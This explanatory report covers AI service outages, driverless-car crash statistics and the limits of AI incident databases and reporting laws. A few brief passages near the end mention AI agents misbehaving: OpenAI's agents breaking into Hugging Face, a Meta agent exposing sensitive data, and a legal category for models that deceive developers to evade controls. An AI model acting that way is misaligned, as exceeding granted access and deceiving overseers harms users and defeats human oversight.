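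Outages at the two companies can also coincide by chance. In Wu's data, Anthropic's disruptions lasted 838 hours in total, or about 35 days, and OpenAI had a disruption about once every four days. If the timings were unrelated, about nine of OpenAI's disruptions would have started while Anthropic was having one. Most disruptions affect only some products or users, so few people would have noticed the overlap. Both companies also had outages earlier, on 3 February, several hours apart, which Tech Times' *ChatGPT Down* (2026) described as separate.

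### What a backup is worth

A business that relies on AI might pay for two services so that one can take over when the other fails. Suppose each is available 99 per cent of the time, and so is down for about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for 0.01 × 0.01 of the time on average, or about 0.9 hours a year.

Suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime has a cause that stops both at once, such as the failure of a shared data centre. Both are then down for 8.76 hours a year from that cause alone. Each service is also down for another 0.9 per cent of the time from separate causes, and these periods overlap by chance for 0.009 × 0.009 × 8,760 hours, or about 0.7 hours a year. The business therefore has neither service for about 9.5 hours a year, more than ten times the figure for independent failures. The second service is still well worth having,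 since one alone would be down for 88 hours. But a third that used the same data centre would hardly help, because the total could not fall below 8.76 hours.

Relying on more than one AI company can make a product less reliable if the product needs all of their services to work. On 3 September the company behind the coding tool Cursor blamed the tool's problems on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. If a product needs two independent services that are each available 99 per cent of the time, it works 98.01 per cent of the time and is down for about 174 hours a year.

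A customer often can't tell which of these calculations applies. Two AI companies with different owners and models may rent computers in the same building, so a single fault there could stop both. A customer who chose one as a backup for the other might not learn about the shared building until that happens.

### How many outages there were

OpenAI's services had frequent problems in the autumn of 2026. In October some people had trouble using ChatGPT on their phones for more than a day and a half, and a login fault on 11 November lasted about ten hours. Conversations failed on 25 November, and the company did not immediately give a cause (UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026)). They failed again for about an hour on 30 November, and again on the morning of 1 December.

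Monitoring firms disagree about the number of such incidents. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reported that IsDown had counted 45 at OpenAI in the 90 days to late October, with a median length of just under two hours. The same outlet's *ChatGPT Down?* reported that another firm, Pulsetic, had counted more than 100 involving ChatGPT between mid-August and mid-November. Wu's registry gives two more figures, depending on which incidents one includes.

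| Count | What it includes | Incidents per 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| IsDown | OpenAI incidents | 45 |
| Pulsetic | ChatGPT incidents, including minor faults in single features | More than 100 |
| Wu, all incidents | OpenAI incidents after removing duplicates | About 88 |
| Wu, narrower count | Disruptions to OpenAI's developer services lasting from an hour to a day | About 24 |

The definitions probably matter more than the difference in periods. Wu's two figures cover the same company over the same 22 months, yet one is almost four times the other. A newspaper could truthfully report either as the number of outages.

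Average lengths also depend on definitions. The disruptions in Wu's narrower count lasted about five hours on average at OpenAI and just under three at Anthropic. Both averages are longer than IsDown's median, but Wu left out disruptions shorter than an hour, and a few very long outages raise an average much more than a median.

The firms also disagree about how severe the outage was. Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT on 3 September, its highest total for a ChatGPT outage in over a year. But Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) classed the same outage as "minor" and recorded a peak of 11 user reports an hour. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) also called it minor.

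Downdetector counts the people who report a problem, not everyone affected by it. About 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT in early 2026, and 340,000 is roughly 0.04 per cent of them. The reports are also unreliable about what has failed. Early on 1 December, OpenAI had a fault in the pages where business customers check their usage. ChatGPT was unaffected, but more than 80 per cent of the problem reports at the time named it, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*.

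User reports are most useful for showing a sudden change. Later that morning they peaked at nearly 1,500, against a normal level of 26, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down*, and this time OpenAI confirmed that conversations were failing. User reports can also reveal problems that a company has not acknowledged. One Monday in mid-November, users complained from the afternoon into the night while OpenAI's status page listed no incident. But neither user reports nor status pages give the share of requests that failed, which is the most important figure and requires a count of all requests. OpenAI published error rates for June 2025, but outsiders can't calculate them for most outages.

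### What people do without the service

Researchers can study how much people depend on AI by comparing people's work during outages with their work at other times, because users don't choose when outages happen. Cheng and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to study trading during ChatGPT outages. Wu argues that trading volumes and prices alone cannot show what the AI was contributing. If trading changes during an outage, traders may have been using the chatbot to decide what to buy or to write trading programs.

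Wu could separate these uses on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. The number of accounts releasing a new program was about a third below normal on the day of an eight-hour disruption, and again two days later. The next day it was 23 per cent above normal, although that rise could be chance. Over all four days, releases were down by about 15 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 30.6). Programs already running were unaffected, and during outage hours they carried out 99 per cent of the usual number of arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences between markets.

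This is what one would expect if developers used AI to write the programs but not to run them, since the programs act within milliseconds and a language model takes seconds to reply. The same developers released other kinds of software at about the normal rate, so the drop did not just reflect a quiet day on the network. But Wu could not see which developers used AI, and the four-day estimate is only just distinguishable from no effect.

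Customer-support staff seem to have coped better. In a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Wu cites, staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, which suggests that they had learned from it. They also had plenty of practice because they still dealt with customers themselves, whereas the operators Bainbridge worried would lose their skills mostly watched a machine do the work.

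Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was a harsher test. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell considerably but soon recovered, and concluded that Italians had found ways around the block. The recovery therefore doesn't show that they could manage without ChatGPT. People can get around a national ban by hiding their location, but that doesn't help when the provider's servers have failed.

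Most outages last hours, so studies of them mainly show what happens when people can postpone their work. They provide less evidence about what would happen if an AI service failed for a week at a company that had dismissed the staff who used to do the job.

### Cars that stop together

When a driverless car can't work out what to do, it usually stops. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called this an important safety feature that causes its own problems. A stopped car can block a road for hours, keep out ambulances and fire engines, and endanger other traffic. In June 2022 a Cruise taxi braked in the middle of a left turn because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car hit it, and people in both cars were injured.

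Many cars can also stop for the same reason at the same time. Cummings describes about 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection to the company's remote-operations centre and caused a large traffic jam, trapping a driver among them. Drivers can usually get past one stopped car on a city street or take another route, but twenty cars stopped in the same few streets can block the other routes too, including the one a recovery truck would take.

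A lost connection is an especially awkward common-cause failure because it also removes a means of recovery. Remote assistants can't guide a car they can't reach, so someone has to go to it. OpenAI's engineers had a similar problem with their disconnected servers in June 2025.

Even when every connection is working, remote assistance can fail as a backup if too many cars ask for help at once. A hypothetical company with ten assistants, each taking three minutes per query, can answer 200 queries an hour, which may be enough on an ordinary day. If 300 cars ask for help within the same few minutes, the last will wait about an hour and a half. A power cut could cause such a rush by turning off the traffic lights at many junctions. Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

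Staff at a self-driving car company may judge their support system by how quickly they answer one car, because they see that every day. They also need to know how many cars could need help at once, how close together those cars would be, and whether the fault that stranded the cars would also stop staff from helping them. The company could limit the number of cars in one district, or give the cars a way to clear a junction without a connection.

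Telling every car to pull over is not always safe. In 2023, a Cruise taxi dragged a woman underneath it while pulling over. The safest course is sometimes to stay put and sometimes to move out of the way, so the car has to judge its surroundings correctly just when its software may be least able to. If it stops in the wrong place and delays an ambulance, a patient could die, and the company's crash rate would not include the death because the car hit nothing.

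## Crash rates of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Crash counts alone can make a growing fleet seem more dangerous even when it is getting safer. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

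Waymo is the only American company that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate for its driverless cars. On the evidence so far, these cars crash much less often than human drivers. The size of the difference depends on which crashes one counts and which human drivers one uses for comparison.

### How to build a crash rate

Data on driverless crashes comes from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. NHTSA then set damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. Human drivers report far less, leaving about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*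 (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body.

Raw crash counts would make driverless cars look worse than they are. Researchers can correct for this by removing minor crashes from the companies' reports or by raising the human crash figure to account for unreported crashes.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers after excluding minor crashes. The three IIHS researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed cases that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving, which left 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered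 yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. This was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also assumes that 32 per cent go unreported to the police. This raises the human rate by 47 per cent, since 68 reported crashes would mean 100 actual ones.

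The two crash rates must also use the same unit. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make the company look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

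### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.8 per cent. From these figures, we can calculate that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes (55 / 0.948) and Waymo's cars had about 3.

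| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The intervals in this table allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human rates as exact. A count as small as three could have been one or six by chance. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of k crashes is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the long-run average. Three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time if m were 8.8, and three or more would be equally rare if m were 0.6. The 95 per cent interval for the average therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85 per cent below 58.

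The count of three may still rise, because Waymo counts a serious injury only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) gives Waymo's claimed reduction as 92 per cent at about 170 million miles, and Quartz gives it as 94 per cent at over 220 million. At the current human rate, both figures also imply about three crashes. Waymo therefore seems to have added none in its last 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 21. At Waymo's own earlier rate, the chance of adding none would be about 17 per cent, so this may be luck, though late police reports would produce the same pattern.

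The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, a reduction of 96 per cent. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48 per cent.

In rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the other vehicle is usually the one that hits the driverless car. Teoh and colleagues found 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes involving a driverless Waymo, and the Waymo was the one hit in 13 of them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. Driverless cars could still contribute to being rear-ended by braking sharply for no good reason. Jang looked for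 signs of this and found none, but the crash reports are not detailed enough to rule it out.

### Who did the counting

Waymo's method has passed peer review. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues used it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* to compare 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving across eleven types of crash. According to Jang, crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly. An earlier paper by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, had found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. That early result has held, as the current figure is 82 per cent after 38 times as many miles.

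These are still Waymo's own studies, and although reviewers can check the methods, they cannot easily check whether the company reported every crash. Waymo replies that federal law requires the reports, that NHTSA can act on inconsistencies, and that its cars' sensors detect even minor contact. The legal requirement does not guarantee complete reports, since Cruise left the most important fact out of a federal report in 2023. However, Waymo would have difficulty concealing many injury crashes, because the injured people, their insurers and often the police know about them.

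Insurance claims are a partly separate check. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared only with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Claims capture some crashes that police records miss, because someone with a dented car has a reason to claim even if nobody called the police. They also tend to reflect fault, whereas Waymo's crash rates include every crash, whoever caused it. The study was not independent of Waymo, though, and three of the six people who wrote an earlier Swiss Re study, which covered 3.8 million miles, also wrote papers on Waymo's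 crash rates.

The IIHS study is the best evidence from outside Waymo, but it too used mileage that Waymo supplied and crash descriptions that companies wrote. Those descriptions can influence how a reader interprets a crash. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, point-of-contact data showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7. Human readers may do better, but they work from the same text.

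### Choosing the human benchmark

In San Francisco, the choice of which human drivers to compare against makes a large difference. The table shows two human benchmarks for injury crashes, in crashes per million miles. One is Waymo's, and the other is derived from the IIHS study by adding Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Benchmark from IIHS data | Waymo's cars |
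|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.96 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.54 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.09 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.87 | 0.67 |

The two benchmarks are nearly equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as the one used by Teoh and colleagues. They used the whole urban area around the city, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo's approach is probably fairer for that reason, but the choice strongly affects the result, because San Francisco accounts for over half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers and less than a third of the miles. Using the lower benchmark for San Francisco alone brings the overall reduction down from 82 to 71 per cent. Also removing the allowance for unreported crashes everywhere still leaves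 a reduction of 57 per cent. That second change is too harsh on Waymo, because its count would still include minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police.

Critics also object that the average driver is an easy standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that these people are on the road, so a comparison with the average shows how its cars change road safety now. It adds that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If, hypothetically, excluding bad driving halved the expected number of serious-injury crashes from 58 to 29, Waymo's three would still be about 90 per cent fewer.

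Professional drivers might be a better comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but at the time Waymo had reported only about a million miles from its driverless pilot. Waymo says no public data cover such drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

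Waymo's cars drive only on mapped urban roads. Comparing them with human drivers in the same places removes much of this advantage. Both sets of figures come from cities with little snow, so they can't be used to compare safety in snow. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because human mileage is available only as a yearly average. This may make its cars look worse in the comparison, since crash rates are generally higher late at night. About 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent for human drivers.

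Of the 64 driverless Waymos in the IIHS study's crashes, 31 were empty, so they had nobody inside to injure. Crashes involving a driverless car are less likely to injure anyone than other crashes, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of that difference. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. The second reply is stronger, because crashes in which airbags deployed were also down by 82 per cent, without any adjustment for unreported human crashes.

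Waymo's comparison excludes freeway driving for both its own cars and human drivers. Leaving freeways out of the human figures was fair when Waymo's cars drove only on ordinary streets. The cars later drove on freeways too, but Waymo says it has too few miles there for a separate comparison. Its 95 per cent figure therefore does not apply to freeway driving, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

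### Deaths and the 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their finding that, given the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence.

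The calculation takes only a few lines. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−rm). For 95 per cent confidence, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of getting that far without a death. Setting e^(−rm) equal to 0.05 gives

m = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Demonstrating a modest improvement over human drivers takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 per cent improvement.

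Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million the test requires, but that requirement assumes no deaths. One fatal crash would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million.

Waymo publishes no separate count of its fatal crashes, but Teoh and colleagues found none in the federal reports to the end of 2024. Waymo's category of serious injury "or worse" includes deaths, so its data imply at most about three fatal crashes on ordinary streets by June 2026, not counting any case still marked "unknown". A crash counts even if the Waymo was not at fault, for example if a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo and dies.

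The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which implies about six over Waymo's distance. Zero or one fatal crash involving Waymo's cars would be statistically significantly fewer than six, but two or three would not, because human drivers would do as well or better more than 5 per cent of the time. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

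Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes. But the study included only crashes that human drivers had, so it could not count any that only the software would cause.

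RAND's calculation also treats the fleet as one unchanging driver. Waymo has changed its software many times, so its total includes miles driven by versions no longer in use. The total is good evidence about what the company has achieved so far, but weaker evidence about a version released last week.

### Tesla's missing mileage

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a comparable rate for its driverless taxis because, as IIHS notes, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Tesla says its taxis have caused no injuries, but that is a narrower measure than Waymo's, which counts every injury crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault.

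The strength of Tesla's claim depends on how many miles its taxis have driven, because a small fleet could have no injury crashes and still be more dangerous than Waymo's. Using Waymo's human benchmark for Austin and the same formula as for deaths, the taxis would need about 0.9 million miles without an injury crash to show that they do better than human drivers. They would need about 5.8 million to show that they do at least as well as Waymo's cars there. For serious injuries, they would need about 18 million miles just to show that they do better than human drivers.

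Tesla publishes figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system. Away from highways, it claims about 1.5 million miles per minor collision, compared with 0.23 million for the average American driver, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Tesla concludes that the system is about seven times safer. But the average driver is a poor match for people who own recent Teslas, and the figures measure the software and its human supervisor together, so they leave out collisions that the supervisor prevents. A driverless taxi has no supervisor to intervene, so these figures cannot be used to predict how the taxis will perform.

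Federal crash reports are of limited help in comparing driverless fleets with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the written accounts through the end of 2024, and some were redacted completely. Companies also fill in the forms differently. For the driver of an empty car, Waymo enters "None", whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang shows that searching the 2021 to 2024 reports only for "None" would find 455 Waymo crashes and just one involving another company.

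### A low average and a recurring fault

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway-safety officials, welcomed the IIHS study. He said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. That is good advice for deciding whether Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but it does not help in deciding whether they have a dangerous fault, because a fault can recur many times without affecting the crash rate.

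Waymo's crash rate does not count the times its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo recalled the cars for these violations but knew of no collisions at the time. The rate also does not count its cars' trips into closed freeway lanes, and it would have excluded any crashes there because it covers only ordinary streets. It omits any harm caused when a stopped Waymo delays an ambulance, although Waymo points out that it includes collisions with its stopped cars. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo causes between two other vehicles without touching either, because police records would not list the Waymo as a crashed vehicle.

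The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Waymo's cars are known to have entered closed freeway lanes about two dozen times in 2026, with no reported collision. If each entry carried a 10 per cent chance of a collision, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none in 24 entries. The record therefore can't rule out a risk that high, which would be unacceptable.

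Even a fault that causes crashes may hardly affect a fleet's average crash rate. Waymo's faulty school-bus software was in wide use for about two months, during which the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles. There is no reason to think the software doubled the rate of injury crashes in that period, but if it had, there would have been about 11 more of them, and the overall reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82 to 81 per cent.

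Human drivers make a far larger total number of dangerous mistakes, but all the cars in a driverless fleet share a software fault, which can recur until engineers correct it. A regulator can therefore accept that driverless cars are safer on average and still restrict them where a fault keeps recurring, as California did with its freeway ban.

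## What incident databases can and cannot count

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. Companies that run chatbots, AI agents or facial recognition publish nothing comparable. People who want to know whether AI failures are becoming more common often use incident databases, which are public collections of cases, mostly from the news.

### Six collections

The founders of the AI Incident Database kept its first thousand or so reports "intentionally broad in nature", ranging from a car that killed a pedestrian to a market crash caused by a trading algorithm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), an entry needs only an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit a report. The newest entry at the end of July 2026 was number 1,618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

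Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use language models to classify that database's incidents, according to their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their tracker adds labels but no new cases. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a separate, hand-curated collection. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to gather news articles and an AI model to label each event as an incident or, if no harm has occurred yet, a hazard.

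Two newer collections are the Agent Incident Registry and RiskNet. Kumar and colleagues limit the registry to AI agents and other autonomous systems. To build RiskNet, Zhang, Ye and colleagues searched about 683 million news items in English and Chinese. The table's figure for AIAAIC comes from *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), and its figure for the MIT tracker comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

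| Collection | Source of cases | What one entry is | Who classifies | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly news reports | An alleged harm or near harm | Human editors | 1,618 entries, July 2026 |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | An incident from that database | Language models | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, March 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Public sources | An incident or controversy | Human editors | More than 4,500 reports |
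| OECD monitor | News articles | An incident or hazard | An AI model | About 17,991, September 2026 |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | An event, campaign or vulnerability | Two people | 487 records, September 2026 |
| RiskNet | News archives, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database | A group of matching reports | AI models | 54,386 incidents, to the end of 2025 |

Some of these entries involve no failure. Of 16 entries in the OECD monitor dated 29 September 2026, the model labelled nine as hazards. One was a forecast that AI would force 11 million American workers to change occupation by 2035. Another was a bank's warning that Meta's shopping agent might take business from Apple. The monitor's total therefore includes predictions as well as AI accidents.

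Other entries describe software that did what its user wanted. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51 per cent of the incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to rob her mother does harm with AI that is working correctly. About half of the database therefore provides little evidence about whether automation is reliable.

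### How several reports become one incident

In December 2018 an automated machine punctured a can of bear-repellent spray in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses the accident to show how the AI Incident Database works. One news report's headline was about 54 workers who needed treatment, and another's was about 24 who went to hospital. An editor had to recognise that both reports described the same accident and file them under one incident. Counting headlines would give two incidents, and adding up their figures would give 78 casualties. The database has about four reports for each incident, so counting reports as incidents would inflate the total about fourfold.

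RiskNet is too large for people to group its reports by hand, so Zhang and colleagues trained a model to detect when two reports describe the same event. They then needed a rule for combining these matches into incidents. If report A matches report B, and B matches C, a loose rule would put all three together, even if A and C have nothing in common. When they tried this, they got a single "incident" containing more than 260,000 reports.

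A stricter rule, which required every report in a group to match every other, produced 54,386 incidents from 264,776 reports. This rule tends to split single incidents into several. On a test set of 351 known incidents, it produced 476, or 36 per cent too many. If it splits incidents equally often in the whole collection, the true number is closer to 40,000.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

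Reports of AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024, according to Booth (2026), who used the AI Incident Database. This could mean that AI is becoming less reliable, but the number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

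Incident databases record failures but not how often people used the systems, so they cannot show by themselves whether the failure rate is rising or falling. Suppose, with invented figures, that a database contains 200 incidents from a year in which people used AI a billion times, and 400 from a later year in which they used it five billion times. If journalists reported the same share of incidents in both years, the rate fell by 60 per cent, from 200 reported incidents per billion uses to 80, even though the number of incidents doubled.

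But journalists may also have lost interest in routine failures. If they reported one incident in ten at first and one in fifty later, the real number of incidents rose from 2,000 to 20,000, and the rate doubled from 2,000 per billion uses to 4,000. The same two totals of reported incidents could therefore mean that AI became much safer or twice as dangerous. Even an accurate figure for total use would not show which happened, and it would be hard to interpret because asking a chatbot for a recipe and giving an agent access to a company's database are very different kinds of exposure.

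Editors' choices affect the count too. Atherton listed 148 new entries for May to July 2026, up 36 per cent from 109 in the previous three months. The three months before that had 108. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had become curious about fake videos in its election and worked backwards through the local press. Without those 15, the rise would be 22 per cent. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Because editors keep adding old cases, the totals for past years also change, as stated in the notes to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

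One prolific source can distort the statistics from a small database. In the Agent Incident Registry, 336 records involve a generative AI system that took an action, and 24 per cent of those involved real harm. A single security-research website supplied 75 of these records, and none of the 75 involved real harm. The share involving real harm rose to 31 per cent when Kumar and colleagues removed that website's records, and to 40 per cent when they removed the ten largest sources.

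Incidents can make up a smaller share of a total even as their number rises. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news, but that could happen because journalists wrote more about new products and stock prices. MIT reports that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud and manipulation rose. If capability and robustness failures went from 50 out of 100 incidents to 80 out of 400, their share would fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

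Definitions also differ between collections and change over time. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC accept events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. If a database began to accept near misses, its total would jump even if events were no more frequent than before. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories also become outdated. A scheme that sorted incidents by technology and was designed before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

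### What the records leave out

News reports seldom explain why a system failed. For 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources do not reveal how any safeguard performed. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for causes, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries contain only basic facts such as the date and the company. Ezell and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where investigators use a standard scheme to trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back through cockpit conditions and supervision to the airline management's decisions. Investigators could not trace a failure this way from newspaper articles alone.

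Incident databases also contain few near misses. Other dangerous industries collect them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system that does so for AI. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but someone outside the company has to find out about them first. Passengers and police saw Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes, but if an employee stops an agent just before it deletes a customer's files, there may be no outside witnesses and no reason to tell anyone.

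Even real harm inside a company can stay hidden. The AI Incident Database includes a case from March 2026 in which an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who were not authorized to see it. The case is listed because it became public, and the public cannot know how many similar cases remain undisclosed.

Some harms do not occur as a single event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, but if it made many of them slightly worse, there might be no individual case serious enough to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and trigger an alert when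 losses exceed a set level. A regulator could ignore a steady 0.07 per cent and investigate if the rate rose to 0.10 per cent. The company would have to share how many people use the product, which the public databases do not record.

### What reporting laws would add

Laws could fill some of these gaps, because governments can demand information that journalists cannot. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine and hiring, to report "serious incidents". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a disruption of infrastructure. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026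 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so this requirement will probably have little effect before then. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul's office has said that developers will have 72 hours to report.

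Gomez and colleagues criticise the European and Californian rules for mostly requiring confirmed harm before an incident must be reported. In California, the theft of a powerful model counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or injury, and by then the best opportunity to limit the damage may have passed. The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. California makes one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably be reportable only under this exception, if at all.

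Aviation law requires reports of much more than accidents. American aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or the failure of a flight control, even if nobody is hurt. In Europe, pilots, controllers and engineers generally have 72 hours to report events that could pose a significant risk. American pilots can also report their own mistakes voluntarily to NASA, which removes their names. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that these reports cannot show how often such events occur. Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because they separately collect the number of flights and hours flown.

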